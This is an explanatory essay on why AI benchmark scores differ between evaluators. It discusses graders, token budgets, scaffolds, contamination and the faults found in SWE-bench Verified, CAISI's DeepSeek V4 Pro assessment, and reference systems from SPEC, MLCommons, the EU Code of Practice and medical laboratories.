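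An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues checked its grading by having two stronger models grade a sample of the same answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the stronger models agreed on 2,370 of 2,373 answers. GPT-4o-mini accepted one of the 2,186 answers that both judged wrong and rejected 22 of the 184 that both judged right, or 12 per cent. That is slightly higher than the imaginary harness's rate of one right answer rejected in ten. Nearly all the errors came from three of the 20 questions in the sample, so they probably affected the six models in much the same way.

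HealthBench questions have no single right answer, so a grader checks each reply against a list of criteria written by doctors. Here the graders' average scores differed by as much as 0.15 out of 1. Replacing the grader could therefore move a HealthBench result by up to 15 points, while using 600 times as many tokens moved it by 0.3 points. An agreement that fixed the token budget but not the grader would do very little for this benchmark.

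Evidence on scaffolds is more limited. McFadyen and colleagues used only one, and they warn that purpose-built scaffolds can substantially change a model's measured capability. Their scaffold let the model submit more than one answer, which raised scores above those for the first answer alone by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. These figures count a question as correct if any answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In the attempts without feedback, scores on most of the tests were lower when the researchers counted only the first or the last answer.

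On prompts, Costa cites work in which repeated measurements of a model's behaviour changed with the order of the items, the persona it was asked to adopt and the conversation so far. *Best Practice*, a guide for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because some store its parameters at lower precision or let it read less text at once. The guide adds that answers can vary between runs even with the temperature at zero.

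The premise therefore holds, but not equally across tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, ordinary differences in procedure can outweigh a seven-point lead. On HealthBench, the choice of grader may affect scores substantially, while the token budget has almost no effect. A list of reference conditions would have to fix different conditions for different tests.

### Several institutes, one model

The most direct test of the premise would be for several bodies to run the same items on the same model, each with its own equipment, and publish the results side by side. The International Network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is well placed to do this. Its members are nine countries and the European Union.

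Two of its members have tested models together. In 2024 the American institute, US AISI (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), and its British counterpart, UK AISI, examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. They ran "separate but complementary tests", which cover more than one institute could alone but can't show whether both would get the same score on the same test. In 2026 they published a joint study of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Such joint work helps institutes learn each other's methods. To measure how much the tester affects the score, they would have to run identical test items separately and then explain every difference in their results.

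The network has put more effort into agreeing on method. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 to compare practices for automated tests, and CAISI (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" the following February. The guide for evaluators came out in July.

### Why there is no standard day for a test score

Suppose that on the 35 °C day of the earlier example the aircraft's take-off run measures 800 m, and a test engineer wants to correct it to standard sea-level air. An aircraft lifts off when its lift equals its weight. Lift is proportional to air density $\rho$ times the square of the speed $V$, so the speed needed satisfies $V^2 \propto 1/\rho$. At a constant acceleration $a$, the distance needed to reach that speed is $V^2/2a$. If the engine's thrust falls in proportion to density, and drag and friction are small enough to ignore, then $a \propto \rho$ and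 the run $s$ is proportional to $1/\rho^2$. The corrected figure is

$$s_{\text{standard}} = s\left(\frac{\rho}{\rho_0}\right)^2$$

At standard pressure the density ratio is 288.15/308.15, or 0.935, and the 800 m run corrects to 700 m. Real corrections include more terms, but they also rest on laws physicists worked out long before this aircraft flew.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule that a score rises by a fixed number of points, $g$, for each tenfold increase in tokens:

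$$Y(r_2) = Y(r_1) + g\,\log_{10}\frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

McFadyen and colleagues calculate a slope like this at the end of each curve to see whether a model is still improving. To use it as a correction, an evaluator would have to know $g$ beforehand, but $g$ varies by test, from 0.1 to 11.7 in the table, and also by model. On FrontierMath, the spread of 11.0 points across models is nearly as large as the average gain, so the error in a correction for any one model could easily be as large as the correction itself.

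$g$ also changes between generations of models. In an earlier report on cyber tests, AISI wrote that until recently extra budget rarely changed results, because models lost track of what they were doing. Models since November 2025 have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. An evaluator who carefully measured $g$ on the older models would have found it close to zero and then applied the wrong correction to every new one.

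AISI found that, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. An evaluator could use this trend to estimate which tasks a given token budget is too small for. But the scatter around the trend is wide, and the trend doesn't show that a particular model would have solved those tasks with a larger budget. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, which it lists as an open question.

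Some scores can be adjusted without a law that relates them to test conditions. If a laboratory records the token count at which the model solved each item, anyone can work out the score at a smaller budget by counting only the items solved within that budget, assuming the model would have worked the same way had it been given the tighter limit. If the laboratory keeps the answers, someone else can regrade them with a different grader years later. Changing the prompt or scaffold, or raising the budget, requires another run, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. AI laboratories therefore mostly have to repeat the test under agreed conditions, whereas aviation engineers can calculate the adjustment.

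### Three ways to agree on conditions

The simplest agreement is to give every model the same budget and scaffold. Costa describes a CAISI evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 that used fixed scaffolds and weighted token budgets. However, a fixed budget goes out of date. On FrontierMath, a common budget rose from 100,000 tokens to a million during 2025. A committee that had settled on the smaller figure would soon have been measuring how models perform when they run out of tokens. Tokens are also an awkward unit, because developers divide text into them differently and charge different prices.

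Alternatively, each developer could report its model's score in the best configuration it can find. This score is more useful to a safety team than one under fixed conditions, since a determined attacker won't stop at the committee's budget. But it is a poor guide for a customer comparing two companies, because the company with more engineers to work on the scaffold may get the higher score with the weaker model.

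McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of score against budget, measured under a stated protocol. Two laboratories can then compare their models at any budget that both curves cover, without first agreeing on a single figure. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, readers can see that the score there is a lower bound. A curve costs more than a single score because someone has to pay for the largest budget. It also deals only with $r$, so differences in prompts, scaffolds or graders still change the results.

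The curve makes the best reference of the three, provided that the laboratories also fix the grader and use at least one scaffold in common. The common scaffold is controversial because a developer can object that it understates some models' abilities more than others'. In the AISI study, for example, the scaffold began summarising earlier work at 130,000 tokens, a limit the researchers chose to suit the models with the smallest context windows, 200,000 tokens. Models with larger windows had to work from summaries just as early. Such a scaffold causes an error that doesn't cancel when a customer compares the scores, as did the harness that suited one model's way of writing answers.

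One reply is to standardise the tuning process and leave the configuration free. The International Network suggests dividing a benchmark's items into three sets. Evaluators examine the first set, typically two to five items, closely to see how the model behaves. They adjust prompts and settings on the second, usually 70 to 80 per cent of the total, and take the reported score from the rest, which they leave untouched until the end. If they tuned and scored on the same items, part of the score would reflect the tuning. This scheme gives every model a fair chance to perform at its best, although the evaluators' skill still affects the result.

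Another reply is that a plain scaffold gives a lower bound, which is how McFadyen and colleagues describe their own results. If a model reaches a danger threshold with simple tools, the developer can't dismiss the finding by saying that better tools would have raised the score. The reply fails when the model stays below the threshold, because a low score with a plain scaffold is weak evidence of safety. The developer then needs to try hard to raise the score before relying on it. A uniform scaffold therefore can't be the only measurement, but a uniform result can still be reported alongside a tuned one.

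### What the official guidance fixes

The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI, part of NIST, released a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and preliminary, and cover choosing a benchmark to fit the purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is for the technical staff of developers, independent evaluators and organisations that deploy AI.

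The International Network built its guide on that draft and takes three design principles from it: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. These principles conflict, since a realistic prompt for one product may suit no other, and a large budget raises costs. For comparability, evaluators following the guide should always grade answers with the same criteria and the same graders, but how they obtain the answers depends on the purpose. They should hold the prompt and settings constant when testing whether a particular prompt works better for one model than another, and adapt both when testing what a model can do at all, because they learn little about a model's ability from a prompt that suits it badly.

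The guide also recommends that evaluators record the model's version and provider, the exact version of the test code, every setting, and the full text of inputs and outputs. Another laboratory could use this record to repeat or regrade the test. But neither the guide nor CAISI's announcement proposes a common token budget, scaffold or grader. The network leaves open whether it is good practice for evaluators with little money to run a cheaper version of a test, and a committee choosing a common budget would have to settle that early.

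## Freezing the test items

Two laboratories that agree on a token budget, a scaffold and a grader can still ask their models different questions. The most literal counterpart of the standard atmosphere would fix the questions too, in a published test suite that never changes. An engineer today can look up the same air density at 5,000 m that a colleague used in 1975. Similarly, an evaluator in 2030 could use a frozen suite to give a new model the same questions another model answered in 2026, if someone had maintained the harness.

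Using the same questions also reduces the role of luck in a comparison. How much depends on what the score is supposed to mean.

### These items, or all items like them

In February 2026 NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a statistical guide for evaluators. NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar items, of which the benchmark is a sample.

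Suppose a model attempts 100 items five times each. It always gets 61 of them right, always gets 19 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, so it scores 71 per cent. Let $q_i$ be its chance of getting item $i$ right, $n$ the number of items and $K$ the number of attempts at each. If only these 100 items matter, the score is uncertain only because of luck in the attempts, and its standard error is

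$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{q_i(1-q_i)}{K}}$$

Only the 20 unpredictable items contribute to the sum. Each adds 0.25/5, or 0.05, so the sum is 1 and the standard error is 0.01, or one percentage point.

If the 100 items stand for a larger population, the evaluator might by chance have picked an easy or a hard set. The standard error is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

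where $s$ is the standard deviation of the average scores on the individual items. Here $s$ is about 0.41, which gives 4.1 points. A thousand attempts at each item would shrink the first error almost to nothing but leave the second at 3.9 points. To reduce that one much further, the evaluator needs more items.

A hypothetical rival always gets 54 items right, always gets 26 wrong and is equally unpredictable on the same 20, for a score of 64. We assume that the stronger model can do every item the weaker one can, plus seven more.

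| What the scores are about | Error in the 71 (points) | Error in the 7-point lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 items only | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| All similar items, both models tested on the same 100 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| All similar items, each laboratory drawing its own 100 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Testing both models on the same items halves the uncertainty in the lead, because a hard set lowers both scores. The reduction would be smaller if the two models succeeded on different items. Using the same items does not reduce the uncertainty in the score of 71 itself, which is what a safety team would care about.

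NIST tried its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks. It warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also recommends a type of regression that estimates item difficulty along with model performance. This narrows the error bars but requires more assumptions.

Most people who read a score want the generalized kind, since they will use the model on problems other than those 100. But the formula assumes that the items still represent the population. If a model has seen 30 of the answers in training, its score on those items is little evidence of how it would do on similar items it hasn't seen, and neither standard error accounts for that.

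### How a frozen suite decays

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers train models on huge quantities of text from the internet, where people post, discuss and copy published tests. Freezing the items makes the problem worse over time, because they have had longer to enter each new model's training data.

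A frozen suite can also saturate when the best models exceed its range. For example, every model CAISI listed scored at least 90 per cent on the mathematics tests it ran in spring 2026.

Unlike the constants of a convention, the answer to a test item can be wrong, and so can the program that checks it. If the suite's maintainer leaves the error in place, every evaluator repeats it. If the maintainer corrects it, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones until somebody reruns the old models, which their developers may have withdrawn.

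### The life of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a test of software repair released in 2023, draws its items from faults that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. For each item, the model gets the fault report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own repair. The harness then runs two sets of checks that are not shown to the model, and the repair has to pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while the second confirms that the rest of the program still works.

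Many of the items were unfair, so OpenAI worked with the makers on a cleaner version. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 items, with three developers looking at each. OpenAI discarded an item if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3 per cent, and chose 500 of the rest. With the best public scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of the new set, against 16 per cent of the old one. Easier items don't fully explain the rise, because scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty. OpenAI still warned that large models had probably trained on the public code the items came from.

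By about August 2025 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9 per cent, and six months later it was 80.9. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 items that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

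In 49 of the 82, the hidden checks required some detail that the fault report didn't mention. One item's checks look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report, so a programmer who fixes the fault but calls the function something else will fail. In another 26, the checks covered work that the item didn't describe. For instance, one real repair had dealt with three faults, but the item described only one. The other seven had assorted problems.

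Those 82 items are 16.4 per cent of the suite, and OpenAI had not audited the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per item. Each could reproduce the original repair or word-for-word details of the fault report for at least some items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one item given only the item's identification code.

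The two problems make each other worse. If no model has seen the answers, a check that requires an unstated name lowers every score, and the ranking may well stay the same. Once some models have seen the original repair, they know the name and pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the checks required but the fault report omitted, and linked it to a later release of the software.

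OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The audit is strong evidence that contamination exists and helps models pass faulty items, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds to scores.

Anthropic reports contrary evidence. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on Anthropic's technical report for its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes how a Claude model compared each repair with the original and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised it. According to *Section 6*, a companion summary, Mythos Preview's gains remained however strictly Anthropic filtered out the suspect repairs. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against the kind of help OpenAI found,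 since a model that remembers only a parameter's name may leave little for a filter to catch.

Scores kept climbing after OpenAI stopped reporting them. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard dated 1 September, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent. That means 15 failures on 500 items, so if the items were the ones OpenAI audited, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers called faulty. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the answers, but we can't tell which from the score. Whatever the cause, the test is now saturated, with the top eight models between 93.4 and 97 per cent and first place four items ahead of third.

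OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public items rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of those items are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken items have checks that an incomplete repair can pass, so faults can raise scores as well as lower them.

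SWE-bench Verified was never quite frozen either, since three organisations reported results under that name for three different sets of items. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 items and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, usually because the missing items wouldn't run on their systems. Epoch uses 484, one of them with amended checks. The omissions probably matter little. For one model that Epoch checked, leaving out the 16 items Epoch omits changed the score from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent.

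### Secret items and the test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

OpenAI's reviewers could find the faults because the items were public, and so could anyone else. But publication also let the items get into the training data. Developers can't easily train on a secret suite, but outsiders can't see whether the questions are fair, the checks work or the results can be repeated, so they have to trust whoever holds it.

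CAISI acted as such a holder when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose developer publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and released the results on 1 May. It had committed in advance to a suite of nine benchmarks in five fields, so that it could not pick tests based on their results. It had kept one of the benchmarks, PortBench, private. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI also used the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Only a few outside parties may have seen that part.

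The table gives percentage scores for DeepSeek's model and two American ones. Opus 4.6 was about two months old at the time, and GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in CAISI's comparison.

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Secret | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
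| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, which estimates model ability and item difficulty together. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own figures as placing the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old.

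DeepSeek's written claim was more modest. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company says that its model falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, which suggests that it trails the leading models by three to six months. DeepSeek and the outside evaluator therefore disagreed by two to five months, but both put the model behind.

DeepSeek's model trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on the two tests with restricted items, but was slightly ahead on average over the last six rows of the table. Contamination could explain this difference, but the results don't establish that it does. The model also trailed by 14 points on the hacking test, whose items come from a public training site. The three tests with large gaps also left more room for a gap, since even GPT-5.5 scored below 80 on all of them, while the mathematics tests were close to saturation.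 To isolate the effect of secrecy, CAISI would have needed public and secret items of the same kind and difficulty.

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) objects that these same three tests account for most of the gap. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest. It scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI also gave each field equal weight and divided that weight equally among the field's benchmarks, so these three carry half the total, counting only the nine benchmarks in the table. CAISI's published error bars come from fitting the tests it chose and don't cover the effect of choosing others.

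Brand also objects to the plain scaffold because developers train their models to work inside elaborate coding tools. Using such tools could shift the comparison in either direction, because they might help the American models just as much. Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

Other measurements mostly give a smaller lag. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks in a similar way and shows a gap of three to seven months. Epoch AI reports an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch compares downloadable models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, so their figures don't measure exactly the same gap. DeepSeek's model is behind the frontier on all of these measurements, but the eight-month figure depends partly on which tests CAISI chose.

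The evaluation also shows that frozen items alone do not make scores comparable. DeepSeek reported 80.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI measured 74 per cent for the same model. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the imaginary models that scored 71 and 64. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. CAISI set a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens, in which text the model reads counts for less than text it writes. CAISI says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs no scaffold, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result almost exactly.

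One way to verify a result from test items that outsiders can't read is for a second institution to run its own tests. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on its own narrow cyber tasks, though on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5. Such agreement doesn't prove that either set of items is sound, but two independently built tests are unlikely to share the same faulty checks.

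An evaluator can commit to a suite for one report and still change it for later ones, and CAISI's own suite soon changed. By July it had added ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, and the results table no longer included ARC-AGI-2. It also listed several older tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, as "historical", though their results still counted toward the overall estimates.

### Between public and secret

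The simplest compromise is to publish some items and hold back the rest. Outsiders can check the public items for faults, and a model that does much better on those than on the hidden ones has probably seen the answers. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, which the test's maintainers can arrange by dividing a single pool at random. Outsiders still can't inspect the hidden items, but because the division is random, they can expect a similar rate of faults in both sets.

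Using hidden items also makes them less secret. CAISI could download DeepSeek's model and run it on servers it controlled, but it reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so every question had to pass through computers it did not control. A contract can forbid a company to keep the questions, but the test's keeper still has to trust the company to comply. A closed model's developer therefore has more opportunity to see a secret test than an open model's developer, which is a problem when the test is meant to compare their models.

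A keeper can also hold back all the items while the test is in use and publish them after retiring the test. Outsiders can then audit the old results, and the prospect of an audit gives the keeper a reason to be careful. But the audit comes too late for anyone who has already bought or released a model based on its score. Publishing the items also makes the test a poor measure of any model trained afterwards, so it can no longer be used to compare new models with old ones, which is the main advantage of a frozen suite.

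OpenAI recommends two easier precautions, putting published items behind a password and marking them with canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers find the items and remove them from their training data. Both help against accidental contamination, but they depend on developers' cooperation. They also can't remove the original material if it was public before anyone made a test of it, as with SWE-bench.

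Evaluators can also replace the items with new ones and try to match the original difficulty. This is easy for arithmetic problems, which need only new numbers, but harder for software faults. *Benchmark Contamination* describes how Anthropic chooses a check for each benchmark based on whether such variants are possible. A model that scores 90 per cent on the original items and 75 per cent on equally hard variants has probably memorised some of the originals.

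Evaluators can't easily tell whether the variants are equally hard. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between the difficulty the question writers had assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models. Experts could therefore write a new set that looked equivalent to them but on which the models scored several points lower, and evaluators would read the drop as contamination or a lack of progress. Evaluators can check for this by running some of the same models on both sets. Costa requires this check for any test whose items are replaced, because otherwise the old and new scores don't form a single series.

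## Freezing a reference system

Laboratories could also link their different tests by running the same model on them. They would agree on one fixed AI model, called a reference system, run it on their own tests, and report how far each new model beats it. They wouldn't have to agree on a token budget, a scaffold or a set of items.

Similar references already exist for computer speed, chatbot safety and European regulation. They differ in how they calculate a result, and none quite does what AI laboratories would need.

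### A reference machine for computer speed

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit, publishes tests of computer speed. SPEC (2026) announced its latest suite for processors in May, with 52 benchmarks drawn from real programs. A machine's score on each benchmark is a reference machine's time divided by its own. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine ran a program that plays Othello in 37,556 seconds and another machine ran it in 2,956, for a score of 12.70. The overall score is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores.

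The choice of mean matters. Suppose machine A runs two programs in 1 and 4 minutes, and machine B takes 2 minutes for each. Against a reference that takes 2 minutes for each, A scores 2 and 0.5 while B scores 1 and 1, so A leads by 1.25 to 1 on an ordinary average. Against a reference that takes 1 and 4 minutes, A scores 1 and 1 while B scores 0.5 and 2, and now B leads by 1.25 to 1. The geometric mean is 1 for both machines in both cases. If $r_i$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the times of the reference, A and B on program $i$, then

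$$\frac{\left(\prod_i r_i/a_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i r_i/b_i\right)^{1/n}} = \left(\prod_i \frac{b_i}{a_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The reference times cancel, so any other reference machine would leave the comparison between A and B unchanged.

SPEC's reference machine therefore provides a unit of speed but doesn't correct the results. SPEC publishes the machine's times, so testers never need to run it. Their results are comparable because they all run the same programs under the same rules. AI laboratories would need a reference system to do much more, because they have not agreed on rules and it would have to remove the effect of the differences.

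SPEC also replaces its reference machine. According to *The SPEC Benchmarks*, the first one, in 1989, was a VAX 11/780. The 2017 suite used a Sun server with 2007 hardware, which SPEC (2016) lists with a score of exactly 1.00. The 2026 suite uses a Lenovo server with a 2019 chip. The programs changed too, and SPEC offers no formula for converting scores from one suite to the other.

### Safety grades relative to other chatbots

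MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a test called AILuminate that sends a chatbot thousands of requests in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. A group of other AI models judges which answers break the rules. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that most grades depend on how the chatbot's violation rate compares with that of a reference system. MLCommons builds the reference from the two safest downloadable models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the higher of their two violation rates.

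The last column below assumes 12,000 requests and a reference that gives a violating answer to 2 per cent of them, or 240.

| Grade | Violating answers | Number in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Under 12 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
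| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 720 |

In the first set of results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good, GPT-4o got Good, and no system got Excellent.

Dividing by the reference should also reduce the effect of the judges' mistakes, since the same judges assess the reference's answers. Division removes an error that multiplies both rates by the same factor, but an error that adds to both pushes the ratio towards 1. AILuminate's judges tend to err by calling safe answers violations. Suppose they do this to 2 per cent of safe answers, and a chatbot's true violation rate is 0.4 per cent against the reference's 2 per cent. The true ratio is 0.2, well inside Very Good, but the measured rates are about 2.4 and 4.0 per cent, a ratio of 0.6, which lowers the grade to Good. If the judges instead missed a tenth of the real violations by both systems, the ratio would stay at 0.2. The grade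 of Excellent doesn't depend on the reference, so with these judges even a perfectly safe chatbot would miss it.

AILuminate's reference changes over time. As small open models become safer, the two best set a higher standard, so an unchanged chatbot can fall from Good to Fair. This suits a buyer who wants to know whether a product is as safe as the alternatives on the market, but it can't be used to tell whether chatbots are safer than they were three years ago. MLCommons also warns that a good grade means low risk relative to the reference, within the hazards tested, not that a system is free of risk.

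### The EU's safe reference model

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It uses a reference to determine how much scrutiny a new model needs. The relevant chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. Its chairs say they assumed it would concern about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

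A developer may treat an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as help with cyber-attacks, on three conditions. The model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, though the Code assumes this for the developer's own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

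A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it opens no materially different route to harm, has no known differences that would materially raise the risk, and scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty in these comparisons. If the model qualifies, the developer need not bring in independent evaluators for that risk. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

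Each developer chooses its own reference, so the Code does not make two companies' results comparable. But unlike AILuminate, it connects a relative result to an absolute judgement. A score no higher than the reference's is reassuring because somebody has already assessed the reference and found its risk acceptable. The connection is weaker for models that were on the market before July 2025, which qualify as references without that assessment.

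The requirement for a full assessment also seems to prevent small increases in capability from adding up without one. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If an exempted model could serve as the next reference, a developer could release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and never carry out a full assessment. But a model that skipped part of the assessment can't qualify as a reference by having completed it.

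### Correcting for the laboratory

Suppose laboratory A scores the reference system at 40 per cent and its new model, X, at 70 per cent. Laboratory B scores the reference system at 50 per cent and its new model, Y, at 74 per cent. Y scored higher than X, but the reference system also scored higher at laboratory B, which suggests that B's test was easier or its conditions more favourable.

One way to correct for this is to convert each score $s$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and subtract the reference's log-odds at the same laboratory.

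| | Score | Log-odds | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference at A | 40% | −0.41 | |
| Model X at A | 70% | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Reference at B | 50% | 0.00 | |
| Model Y at B | 74% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

After the correction, X leads Y by 1.25 to 1.05. In percentage terms, we would expect Y to score about 65.5 per cent at laboratory A, compared with 70 per cent for X.

Subtracting percentage points would have given the same order here, but it can give impossible scores near the top of the scale. If a model scored 95 per cent at A, 55 points above the reference, the same lead at B would put it at 105 per cent. Log-odds avoid this because equal steps correspond to smaller changes in the score as the score nears 100 per cent.

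The correction assumes that the log-odds of a score are the sum of a term for the model and a term for the laboratory. With $\theta_m$ for the ability of model $m$, and $d_\ell$ for how easy the test and conditions are at laboratory $\ell$,

$$\ln\frac{s_{m,\ell}}{1-s_{m,\ell}} = \theta_m + d_\ell$$

Subtracting the same equation for the reference system, whose ability is $\theta_0$, removes $d_\ell$ and leaves $\theta_m - \theta_0$. This works only if $d_\ell$ does not depend on $m$, so whatever raises scores at laboratory B must raise the log-odds of the reference and the new model by the same amount.

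Even when the assumption holds, the correction adds noise, because each laboratory's score for the reference has a random error of its own. The standard error of the log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{n s(1-s)}$ for a test of $n$ items. If each laboratory uses 100 items, the four errors combine to about 0.43, twice the size of X's lead of 0.21. The laboratories would need about 1,700 items each to bring the error down to half the lead. (This treats the four errors as independent. In practice the reference and the new model attempt the same items at each laboratory, which should reduce the error somewhat.)

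### Commutability

Medical laboratories have used shared references for decades, and they call the property on which the correction depends commutability. A reference material is commutable if it behaves in different measuring systems as real patients' samples do. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs* that the same amount of a substance should produce the same response whether it is in the reference material or in a routine sample. They stress that commutability depends on both the material and the pair of measurement procedures being compared, so a material that is commutable for one pair may not be for another.

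It can fail because makers have to process a reference material to keep it stable. The three materials in the study are human blood with certified amounts of metals such as lead and cadmium. To make them, technicians broke open the blood cells, removed the debris, added calcium and extra metal, and freeze-dried the result. An instrument might respond differently to this processed blood than to fresh blood.

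*Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* (Jones, Webb and colleagues, 2016) describes a reference standard that would have made test results less accurate. Cytomegalovirus is dangerous to transplant patients, and doctors decide on treatment partly by measuring the amount of virus in plasma or whole blood. When the researchers diluted samples from 20 patients in both fluids, the two sets of readings agreed. But the World Health Organization's standard, a freeze-dried preparation of the virus, read about 0.4 log units lower in whole blood than in plasma, a factor of 2.5. A laboratory that calibrated its whole-blood test with this standard would have wrongly concluded that the test read too low, and would have raised every patient's result 2.5-fold.

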